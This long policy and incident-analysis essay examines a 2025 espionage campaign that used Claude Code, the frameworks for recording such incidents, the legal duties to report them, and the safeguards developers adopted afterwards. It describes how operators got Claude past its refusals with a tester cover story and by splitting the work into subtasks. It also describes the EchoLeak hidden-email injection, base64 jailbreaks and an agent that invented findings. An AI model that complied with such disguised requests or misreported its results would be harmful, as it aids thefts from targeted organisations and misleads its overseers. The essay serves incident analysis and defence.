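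Parts of the 2025 campaign fit this scheme well. Anthropic's late detection counts as a failed defence, and its decision to keep offering Claude Code after the extortion case counts as an organisational influence. The operators are harder to place because they intended harm, unlike the people involved in an ordinary air accident.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks a chain of events is too simple an explanation for an accident. Her slides include a diagram of a ferry that capsized after a captain hurried to leave, a deckhand did not close the doors and a bosun did not check them. An investigator could stop there and blame the three men. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, course notes on her accident analysis method, calls this temptation "root cause seduction". Investigators who give in to it usually blame an operator's error or a technical fault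 and ignore management, so the same accident keeps happening.

Leveson also objects that older methods assume a component must have failed. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly argue that harm from AI agents can come from how the parts interact, even when each part works as expected. In the 2025 campaign, an instance of Claude that checked one password may have behaved reasonably, given what it had been told.

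### System, context and cognition

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this kind of analysis to AI agents and divides causes into three groups.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to one use, and include how the user defined the task, what tools the agent had, and what information it received.

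Cognitive errors are closest to the harm. An agent can fail to notice something (observation), miss its significance (understanding), choose badly (decision-making) or carry out its choice badly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these terms for flaws in behaviour and do not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

The framework also specifies the records investigators need to test each suspected cause. User prompts and tool details help with contextual factors, and system documentation and change logs help with system factors. For cognitive errors, investigators need the model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, and details such as timestamps. The reasoning traces also help with the other two groups.

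Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. The system factor was scaffolding that did not filter out the instructions, and the contextual factor was the email itself. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. There was not enough public information to determine which, and the same uncertainty remains about why Claude complied in 2025.

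### The framework applied to the 2025 campaign

In the table below, "reported" means Anthropic presented the factor as a finding. "Inferred" means the factor is an interpretation of what happened, by Anthropic or someone else.

| Factor | In the 2025 campaign | Status | Records that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System: feedback | Training may have made Claude too ready to help people who said they were testers | Inferred | Training documentation |
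| System: learning method | Refusal training may not have carried over to disguised requests | Inferred | Training documentation, change logs |
| System: system prompt | Anthropic's standing instructions may have said too little about security work | Unknown | The system prompt |
| System: scaffolding | The operators' framework split up the attack and combined the results | Reported | Logs from each component |
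| Context: task | The operators presented the attacks as defensive tests | Reported | User prompts |
| Context: tools | Claude could run commands on dedicated penetration-testing machines | Reported | Tool records |
| Context: information | Single tasks did not reveal the malicious purpose | Reported, but unknown for the instances that divided up the work | Everything each instance received |
| Cognition: observation | Claude may have overlooked warning signs | Unknown | Reasoning traces, actions |
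| Cognition: understanding | Claude believed the cover story | Inferred | Reasoning traces, actions |
| Cognition: decision-making | Claude may have suspected an attack and continued | Unknown | Reasoning traces, actions |
| Cognition: action execution | Claude listed logins that did not work | Reported | Responses, tool results |

Claude's belief in the cover story counts as inferred, although Anthropic stated it as a fact. The context is much better documented than Claude's reasons for complying, so someone who used only the reported rows would learn a lot about what the operators did but little about whether Claude's training was at fault.

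The records that could fill the gaps may be gone by late 2027, unless Anthropic has reason to keep them longer. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's policy was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a violation. Replaying the attacks would also require the same version of the model in the same software environment.

Several causes are missing from the table because the framework has no obvious place for them. The scaffolding category could cover a filter that missed one suspicious request, but Anthropic's late detection also involved a pattern across many accounts. Under HFACS, the late detection would be recorded as a failure of supervision or defence. The flaws in the victims' networks are outside the agent, and the operators' malice appears only through the task they gave it. Ezell and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, so an investigator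 could add these causes. A form based strictly on the framework would omit three of the campaign's four main contributing causes, or reduce them to details of Claude's situation.

### An agent that succeeded at a harmful task

Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as flaws that make an agent fail at "the intended task". Claude mostly succeeded at the task its users intended, so the definition may not seem to apply.

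Ezell and colleagues avoid this problem by also counting cases where an agent performs an unintended or undesirable task. In one of their examples, which is close to the 2025 campaign, some models comply with a malicious request if the user encodes it in base64, a way of writing data as letters and numbers. They call this a failure of understanding, because the model did not recognise the request as malicious. The user got what he wanted, so the standard here must be what the developer intended. By that standard, Claude's compliance in 2025 can be an error too.

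Investigators still need to apply the framework carefully when users and developers want opposite things. For example, Claude listed logins that did not work, which was a failure at the operators' task and hindered the theft. An investigator who simply listed Claude's errors would group this one with Claude's acceptance of the cover story, which made the theft possible. Each entry should therefore state whose task the agent failed at and whether the error made the harm more or less likely.

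The word "error" can also be unfair to the model. The framework's list of errors includes drawing conclusions from misleading information, whether or not a better agent would have done the same. If an instance of Claude lacked context, the useful cause to record is the missing information, since retraining the model's judgment would achieve little.

### Newer ways to record agent incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent incidents and demonstrated flaws made public since 2022. It has separate fields for how each event came to light, what part the AI played, how the event started, how autonomously the agent acted, what guardrails were involved and whether anyone suffered real harm. Coders mark a field as unknown when the source lacks the information. Every record must include a source and a supporting quotation.

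Coders would plausibly record the 2025 campaign in the registry as an attack "in the wild" that caused real harm, in which the agent acted and the starting point was misuse. Its autonomy is harder to code, but "semi-autonomous" fits better than the category for agents whose consequential actions need approval. Although the operators approved the main steps, coders are supposed to record the highest level of independence the agent showed, and Claude ran many harmful commands without approval for each one. The registry also labels the Replit agent that deleted a live database "semi-autonomous", because it acted without approval for each command on a task its user had delegated.

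Separate fields can prevent a mistaken conclusion about causes. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 8 percent of those about assistants and 54 percent of those about fully autonomous systems. This difference does not show that autonomy causes harm, because the two groups of records came from different mixes of sources. Researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, which rarely hurt anyone, made up 76 of the 83 assistant records, while 33 of the 59 records about fully autonomous systems were real attacks or failures without an attacker. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each group had the same mix of sources, the figures were 42 and 45 percent. They do not claim to have measured whether autonomy affects harm.

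The registry has two weaknesses for a case like the 2025 campaign. It reserves the label "safety failure" for events without an adversary, so the campaign could not get it even if Claude had ignored obvious warning signs. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources lack information on how the controls performed, which someone studying failed refusals most needs to know. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they code it.

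Pustozerova and colleagues focus on what to log during an attack on an agent. Drawing on 23 experts, they list items such as reasoning text, the tools available to the agent, the tools it used, messages between agents, and the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the work. For the 2025 campaign, the delegation chain and the messages would show how much of the plan each instance of Claude had received. The researchers also want reports to separate the autonomy a system's design allows from the autonomy the agent exercised.

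They warn that a compromised agent might alter its logs to hide what it did. Claude's invented findings show that an agent's notes can be wrong even when it isn't hiding anything, so investigators should rely on the tools' own output where they can.

Pustozerova and colleagues say the framework of Ezell and colleagues is for incidents unrelated to security. That description seems too narrow, since EchoLeak was a security flaw. Pustozerova and colleagues' own scheme might not cover the 2025 campaign. They point out that an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user, and that people disagree about whether this is a security incident. The campaign's operators were account holders, so the answer depends on whether having an account is enough to make someone trusted.

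### One decisive mechanism for each attack

In a survey of attacks on AI agents, *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) instead breaks each compound incident into "atomic" attacks and gives each one a single class, based on its decisive causal mechanism. Separate fields record each attack's target, delivery route, effects and other features. Two attacks count as different if their mechanisms or points of attack differ materially, or if differences in, for example, access or activation make them different processes. An attack that passes through several stages or does several kinds of damage still counts as one.

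In one example from Truong-Le and colleagues, someone had planted a hidden trigger in an agent to make it misbehave when it used a tool. One coder classed the mechanism as an attack on tools and another as a backdoor. The researchers chose the backdoor because the tool was only where the damage appeared.

By the same reasoning, the decisive mechanism in the attack on Claude was whatever got it to cooperate, and the effect appeared in the hacking tools. But it is unclear which of the survey's eight classes fits. The class for prompt injection covers agents that confuse data with instructions, whereas the operators gave Claude instructions directly. Another class covers attackers who use "seemingly valid substeps" to produce a malicious result. That is a good description of how the operators split up the work, but a weaker one of the false identity. The survey covers only attacks on agents,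 so the break-ins at the target organisations would need separate records in another scheme.

This rule makes totals easy to calculate, and splitting an incident avoids having to choose between a jailbreak and a theft. But it is hard to decide where to split. Two independent coders disagreed more about what counted as an attack than about how to label one. Between them they identified 367 attacks, of which only 164 were on both lists. They chose the same class for 79 percent of the 159 attacks that could be compared. The record also has to link the parts, or readers will not know that the deception of Claude led to the thefts.

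### The objection that a long list hides responsibility

A list of many causes can suggest that everyone was a little responsible and nobody has to answer for the harm. In a list for the 2025 campaign, the operators' decision to steal would be one of a dozen entries, alongside an unclear system prompt. A developer could also use such a list to distract from its own mistakes.

Defenders of these methods reply that they are not meant to assign blame. *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, a reference article on the scheme, says the goal of HFACS is to understand causes and "not to attribute blame". That describes its purpose fairly, but readers will still draw conclusions about blame.

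Naming one cause can also hide responsibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives an example from Leveson's work. In one seven-year period in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railway workers died and 170,000 were disabled while coupling trains. Managers attributed this to worker error. Deaths fell after the government banned coupling by hand, which suggests that the managers had blamed the wrong people.

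The campaign's operators intended to steal, however, whereas the railway workers did not intend to be hurt. A record can list intent in a separate field so that malice is not treated as just another technical factor. It can also name who could have changed each cause. Ezell and colleagues already use their categories to identify remedies for different parties, such as better filtering of an agent's inputs and blocking its access to dangerous websites.

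A long list of causes also does not show which to fix first. Shappell and Wiegmann hoped that coding many accidents in the same way would support "data-driven investment strategies", with safety officials spending money on the causes found most often. This makes sense in aviation, but the agent registry has too many blanks for it, and a common cause is not always the best one to fix. Almost every network intrusion exploits some weakness in the network, for example, but patching might not prevent more thefts than earlier detection would. Experiments that remove one cause at a time are better evidence of which causes to fix first.

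Thorough analysis also takes a lot of work. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021) found that a lack of time and knowledge hindered the use of Leveson's method in healthcare. Pustozerova and colleagues worry about the administrative burden of long reports, and leave open which fields should be compulsory. A short compulsory form, with a full investigation only for serious incidents, would reduce the work. For incidents like the 2025 campaign, the form should at least record what the user intended, what the user told the model, what information each instance had, and when the developer noticed.

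## When the law requires a report, and whether the cause matters

According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic told the authorities and some industry partners about the 2025 campaign. If the same campaign happened today, California's AI law would almost certainly not require Anthropic to report it, and the European Union's might not either. Both laws require developers to report serious incidents, but they define these mainly as deaths, injuries, disrupted infrastructure and damaged property, whereas the campaign's operators stole information. The breached organisations also have reporting duties, which fit a theft of secrets much better.

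### The European Union's list of harms

The EU's AI Act places its main reporting duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, here Anthropic. The Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), essentially defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market.

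Article 55 requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Whether the duty applied to the 2025 campaign therefore depends partly on which Claude model the operators used.

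As Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms:

1. someone's death, or serious harm to their health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

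Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries. The group broke into critical infrastructure, according to Anthropic's study of banned accounts, but there is no report that it disrupted any. Spies usually want a network to keep running so they can keep reading what is on it.

The third harm is more promising, because privacy and the protection of personal data are fundamental rights in the EU. If the stolen databases contained information about people there, someone could argue that the theft infringed obligations that protect those rights. But it isn't clear whose obligations these would be, because data-protection law mostly binds the organisations that hold the data, and a company can lose data to a skilled thief without breaking it. The argument is stronger for GTG-20006, the group with apparent ties to Russian intelligence, because it copied entire mailboxes, which are certain to contain personal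 information.

Whether the fourth harm applies depends on what counts as property, which the AI Act does not define. A copied file is still on its owner's server. The owner of a stolen chemical formula may have lost a great deal of money, but "serious harm to property" is an awkward description of that loss.

None of the four harms depends on anyone's intentions. Recital 115 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This includes use by an attacker, so misuse is as reportable as a malfunction. Because an indirect contribution is enough, Anthropic would not have to decide whether the main cause was the operators, Claude, the company's monitoring or the victims' networks.

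### The five-day deadline for cyberattacks

A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, sets out how providers can meet the Article 55 duty. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. The deadline for a first report runs from when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

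The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks, but it may not require a report of every attack. Its glossary gives precedence to the definitions in the AI Act, and the Act's list of four harms does not mention cyberattacks. On a strict reading, the deadline applies only to a cyberattack that has also caused one of those harms. If an attack seriously damaged property, for example, the report would be due in five days instead of 15. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* instead lists major cybersecurity breaches among the serious incidents that companies must report.

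The strict reading is probably correct, since a voluntary code can't widen a definition in the law it implements. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists "cyber offence" among the risks that every signatory must assess. Its examples include finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing exploits and scaling up attacks, which closely match the 2025 campaign. Under the strict reading, Anthropic therefore has to plan for such a campaign before it releases a model but, oddly, may not have to report one that takes place.

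A cautious provider would report anyway. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether that principle will hold in practice.

### What a European report would contain

If the campaign counted as a serious incident, Anthropic's first report would have been due about halfway through its ten-day investigation. The Code requires less information in this initial report, which covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the provider's response. The provider can state that it does not yet know some of these details. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

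The final report must also include a root cause analysis. The provider has to describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them, and "any failures or circumventions" of its safeguards. For the 2025 campaign, this would mean the operators' prompts and an account of how they got past Claude's refusals. Outsiders lack this evidence, which they would need to decide whether Claude held a false belief or had a weak disposition to refuse. A report might not give it to them, because the AI Office has to treat such information as confidential, but an official could at least check the developer's diagnosis.

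Under the European rules, whether a provider has to report an incident depends on the harm. The provider describes the causes in the report, but it doesn't have to choose between "misuse" and "alignment failure" before it knows which is right.

The Code also requires providers to keep the relevant documents for at least five years. When Ezell and colleagues wrote about Anthropic's policy, the company ordinarily kept records of a violation for up to two years, so investigators would have considerably more time to replay a reportable incident.

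Most of the organisations targeted in 2025 were apparently not breached. The Code defines a "near miss" as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Under the Code, providers include data on near misses only when they report an incident that did happen, and only where they can reasonably assume a connection. If the operators had failed against all 30 targets, Anthropic would not have had to report any of the near misses under the Code.

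The Commission has published a form for these reports, with fields that follow the Code's list. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the form to 4 November 2025, nine days before Anthropic announced the campaign.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

The Article 55 duty on general-purpose models is separate from Article 73, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes the Article 55 duty. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* gives some of the draft's examples of what can start an incident, including misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and downtime. These are ordinary faults that involve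 no attacker.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include general coding agents like Claude Code, so Article 73 would probably not apply to the 2025 campaign. It could apply if attackers misused a high-risk product built on the same model, since Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident. The deadline is 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm, and there is no separate deadline for cyberattacks.

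According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But EU amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as those requirements, so the reporting duty may have little to apply to until those dates.

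The amendments also changed who receives some of these reports. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. Exceptions include AI for critical infrastructure. If Anthropic sold a hiring tool based on Claude, its reports on the model and on the tool would both go to the AI Office.

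### California's four kinds of incident

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), so it did not apply to the 2025 campaign. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold Anthropic's largest models have probably passed. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database entry *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

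There are four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is when someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authorisation, and this results in death or injury. The operators used Claude as customers and never had its weights. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. The third is a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and nobody has reported a death or injury in this case.

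The fourth kind, which requires no death or injury, is a model using deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In the 2025 campaign, the operators deceived Claude, but Anthropic has published no evidence that Claude deceived Anthropic.

Amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Developers therefore don't have to report every near miss, but some dangers will go unreported until someone is hurt.

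That leaves catastrophic risk as the only realistic route to a report. The definition has two main conditions. One concerns scale: a developer's model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The other concerns what the model does, and any one of these is enough:

- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
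- it carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- it evades the control of its developer or user

The second condition is met when a terrorist uses a model to work on a nerve agent, even if the terrorist supervises every step. For cyberattacks, the definition requires the model to have acted without supervision, so a spy who supervises a model's attack on a network does not meet the condition.

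The condition on scale alone probably excludes the 2025 campaign. SB 53 defines property as including intangible property, so stolen trade secrets are more likely to count than in Europe, although a company that still has its secret may not have "lost" it. Even so, if the four successful break-ins that VentureBeat reported counted as a single incident, they would have had to average more than $250 million in losses each. If they counted as separate incidents, at least one would have had to cause more than $1 billion in losses.

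The extortion case from August 2025 falls short by even more. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the top of the usual range, the total would have been $8.5 million. The victims' other losses would raise that total, but probably not a hundredfold.

### Whether the approval gates count as supervision

If the damage had passed $1 billion, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the operators' approvals amounted to meaningful human oversight. Paul, Weiss says the operators maintained "minimal engagement and supervision". That is still some supervision, so the natural conclusion is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover the campaign.

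One argument for the opposite conclusion is that the approvals were not meaningful. The reviews were so short that the operators could have been little more than rubber stamps, and the word "meaningful" has to exclude some approvals. But the operators could stop an attack before the break-in, so their approval of that step looks meaningful even if it was quick.

The definition refers to "conduct" without specifying how much of it to consider at once, so the result could also depend on how a court divides up the attack. In the database example, Claude created a hidden account and downloaded the results before anyone reviewed them. A court might find that nobody had supervised those acts if it looked at them separately, but it would find several approvals if it looked at the whole attack on that target.

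The third argument is that supervision by the attackers should not count as human oversight. People usually want human oversight of AI because a person can prevent harm, but the operators' oversight made the thefts more effective. The law's wording is against this argument, because the clause on cyberattacks refers only to "human" oversight, and the operators were human. The drafters specified particular people when they wanted to, as in the clause on evasion, which names the model's "frontier developer or user".

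Supporters of a broader reading can point to the bill's opening findings, which list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". This shows legislators were worried about people like the operators. But findings explain why a law exists, and courts rarely use them to remove a condition from a definition.

Other cases are easier to classify. The operator in the Mexican intrusion supervised the AI closely, sending about one prompt for every five commands. By contrast, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who stole data from a software provider's customers set the goal but left nearly all of the work to AI agents. Setting a goal is not the same as overseeing the work, so this case might satisfy the clause.

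The incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems during tests probably would too, since no human approved the attacks. But they were much too small to meet the condition on scale. They also don't fit the fourth kind of incident, because Anthropic found that the models never tried to hide what they had done.

The case for the supervision clause is reasonable. Criminals already cause enormous losses with ordinary software, and a law on frontier AI should probably focus on what is new. An AI system that attacks by itself is new, and police can't deter it as they can a person. But the clause makes a developer's duty depend on how the attackers organise their work. If a group removes its approval gates to save time, the developer may have to report an attack that it wouldn't have had to report otherwise. The developer also has to work out how closely strangers were supervising an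 agent, often from incomplete logs and within 15 days.

A Californian report contains much less than a European one. It must state the date, why the incident qualifies, briefly what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to give a root cause. Part of the cause affects whether an incident is reportable in California, but the report needs to include little about it. EU law relies less on the cause to determine whether an incident is reportable, but requires more detail about it in the report.

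Members of the public can also report incidents through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A victim of a campaign like the one in 2025 could use it, but nobody would be required to.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version tied incidents to its own thresholds for critical harm, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. The 2025 campaign would therefore fail to meet the definition in New York for the same reasons as in California, including the question about supervision.

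The main difference is the reporting deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. That is a fifth of the time California allows, and it would make the supervision clause even harder to apply, since Anthropic needed ten days to map the 2025 campaign.

### What the breached organisations have to report

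Cybersecurity laws put duties on the organisation whose network was breached, whoever or whatever breached it. The EU's main law of this kind is the NIS2 Directive, which member states implement through their own laws. It applies to medium-sized and large organisations in many sectors, including digital services, chemicals and public administration, so it would cover many of the kinds of organisation the operators targeted. Defence and national security bodies are largely exempt.

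Under NIS2, an organisation must report a significant incident, meaning one that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to it, or considerable damage to others. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The damage to others can be "non-material", which can include harm from the theft of confidential information. For cloud companies and some other digital services, the Commission has specified that the theft of trade secrets is enough by itself to make an incident significant.

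Banks report major computer incidents under a different EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents*, a bank whose own high-risk AI system is involved has to add a report under the AI Act only if fundamental rights are affected, as when software discriminates between loan applicants. The 2025 campaign would have led to only the first kind of report, because the AI was on the attackers' side.

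In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives organisations in critical sectors 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A substantial loss of confidentiality can qualify, so a large theft of secrets would count. The duty begins only once the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule to May 2026, so CIRCIA did not oblige any victim to report in September 2025.

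The cause barely affects whether a victim must report under these laws. NIS2 requires the victim to state early on whether it suspects a malicious act, and later to give the probable root cause. A victim could do both correctly without mentioning AI, because its logs might look the same as they would after an attack by human hackers.

The victim's deadline also starts only when it learns of the break-in, and some victims may learn of it from the developer. Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate", by its own judgement. The Code of Practice and SB 53 require reports to public authorities, but neither requires the developer to warn organisations attacked using its model. If Anthropic had stayed silent, a victim with poor monitoring might never have known it had a break-in to report.

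### The same damage with different causes

To separate the effect of the cause from that of the harm, suppose an attack permanently destroys property worth $2 billion at one European company subject to NIS2, so the scale of the harm is no longer in doubt.

| How the attack happened | EU duty on the model's provider | California's duty on the developer | NIS2 duty on the victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
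| Criminals use an AI agent and approve its main steps | Report | Probably no report | Report |
| Criminals start the agent and approve nothing afterwards | Report | Probably report | Report |
| The agent strays from an honest user's task while nobody is watching | Report | Probably report | Report |
| Criminals do everything by hand | No AI model to report on | No AI model to report on | Report |

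Only California's answer changes between the first two rows, although the criminals' purpose and the damage are the same. Its rule depends on the AI's autonomy rather than on whether the cause was misuse or alignment failure, so it gives the same answer for the second and third rows even though only the second is misuse. A government that counted these reports would learn something about unsupervised agents but would badly undercount misuse.

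The next table applies the laws to the actual campaign, as if it happened once each of them was in force.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | First deadline | What it would see of the 2025 campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Anthropic, to the AI Office | 5 days for a cyberattack | The thefts and Claude's part in them, if they infringed fundamental-rights obligations or seriously harmed property |
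| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Nothing, because Claude Code is probably not high-risk |
| California's SB 53 | Anthropic, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Almost certainly nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Anthropic, to the state | 72 hours | Almost certainly nothing |
| NIS2 | Breached organisations in the EU, to a national authority | 24 hours | The break-ins and thefts, but not necessarily any AI |
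| CIRCIA | Breached critical infrastructure in the US, to the federal cybersecurity agency | 72 hours | Substantial break-ins and thefts, but not necessarily any AI |

### Secrets stolen without death or damage

A government can learn of the thefts from reports the law requires of victims, and reports required of AI developers could explain how an AI system carried them out. In espionage cases, the developers' reports may never arrive. An official with reports from four companies might not realise that one group had used the same AI service against all of them, and Anthropic, which could see the connection, might have no legal duty to report it.

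The OECD's proposed reporting criteria would capture more of the event, but they are voluntary. Anthropic's public report was also voluntary, and the company chose what to leave out.

One remedy would be to make developers report any confirmed break-in to which their model materially contributed, whatever the victim lost and however closely the attackers supervised the model. This might produce roughly one report a week from a large developer, which regulators could manage. Anthropic's study of banned accounts covered 832 over about a year, or 16 a week, which would be a heavy load if each needed an investigation. But only 54 of them, about one a week, had used Claude to move between systems inside a network. The true figure could be lower or higher, since some of those 54 may have had no real victim and the study left out many banned accounts. The rule would cover a campaign like that of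 2025.

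## Whether the assigned cause changes which safeguards follow

People name causes partly to decide what to fix, and each label for the 2025 campaign suggests different safeguards. If the campaign was misuse, the developer should check who its users are, ban the malicious ones and share what it knows about them. If it was an alignment failure, the developer should train the model to test claims of authorisation and to notice what a series of small tasks adds up to. If it was a security failure, the developer should monitor activity across sessions, customers should protect their keys to AI services, and the targets should patch their networks.

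### Safeguards and the labels they serve

Most of these safeguards would help under more than one label.

| Safeguard | Label that suggests it | Other labels it serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks on users | Misuse | Security failure, since fake accounts become harder to open |
| Account bans | Misuse | None |
| Sharing threat information | Misuse | Security failure, since targets can search their own logs |
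| Blocking individual requests | Misuse | Alignment failure, since it catches some requests the model wrongly accepts |
| Training to test claims of authorisation | Alignment failure | Misuse |
| Training to notice the purpose of a series of tasks | Alignment failure | Misuse |
| Monitoring across sessions and accounts | Security failure | Misuse and alignment failure |
| Protecting keys to AI services | Security failure | Misuse, since attackers use stolen keys to hide |
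| Patching networks | Security failure | Misuse and alignment failure, since a patch stops spies and stray agents alike |

Every safeguard except account bans is useful under more than one label, so the choice of label affects which safeguard people think of first more than which ones would help. That can still matter, because a team with a limited budget may implement only the first safeguard it thinks of.

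### Anthropic's response

In November 2025 Anthropic responded mostly with measures suited to misuse, and added some monitoring. It banned accounts, improved its classifiers, and was developing ways to investigate large attacks spread across many accounts. It did not mention retraining Claude to question people who claim to be testers, which would have been a high priority if the cause had been classified as an alignment problem. It may have done this, since it wrote that the attack pattern now informed its wider safety controls.

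A bigger change came with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026. According to the security site AppSec Santa (2026), it added classifiers that scan each request before the model can respond. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides blocked work into two categories. "Prohibited use", such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, is blocked for everyone. "High-risk dual use" covers work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a flaw, and security professionals can apply to have it unblocked. Much of what Claude did in the 2025 campaign would fall into one of these categories.

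These classifiers are separate AI systems, so an attacker who has convinced Claude of a cover story still has to get past them. But they also judge text, and Anthropic acknowledges that users can sometimes trick them too.

Anthropic wrote that context separates legitimate from harmful dual-use work: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" In 2025 Claude had only the operators' own claims about both. The company now seeks evidence from outside the conversation through its verification programme for defenders. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Penetration testing firms need evidence such as a recognised accreditation. In-house testing teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

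Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, for defensive work, authorised attacks, and tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse. Members must also replace any API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

The programme addresses the weakness that the operators exploited, although Anthropic never called that weakness an alignment failure. Claude no longer has to decide by itself whether a stranger who wants help with an exploit is really a tester. But Anthropic still relies on members' word that they have permission for each test, so a verified firm could attack a network without permission.

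### OpenAI's route to similar safeguards

OpenAI adopted similar measures for a different stated reason. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its framework for severe risks, a level that requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, using classifiers to flag suspicious activity, and rerouting risky traffic to a weaker model. OpenAI also planned to switch from checking whole accounts to checking individual requests in most cases.

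Security professionals who needed the stronger model could verify their identity through a scheme described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company also committed $10 million in credits to help defenders use its models.

OpenAI has since expanded the scheme under the name Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and its Red tier is for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. Members need the Red tier to get fewer refusals from some newer models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, but Blue is enough for the older GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's listed eligibility checks for individual members include identity verification and hardware security keys. The identity check guards against a malicious member, and the key guards against someone who steals an honest member's password, so the scheme includes safeguards for incidents labelled as misuse and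 for those labelled as security problems.

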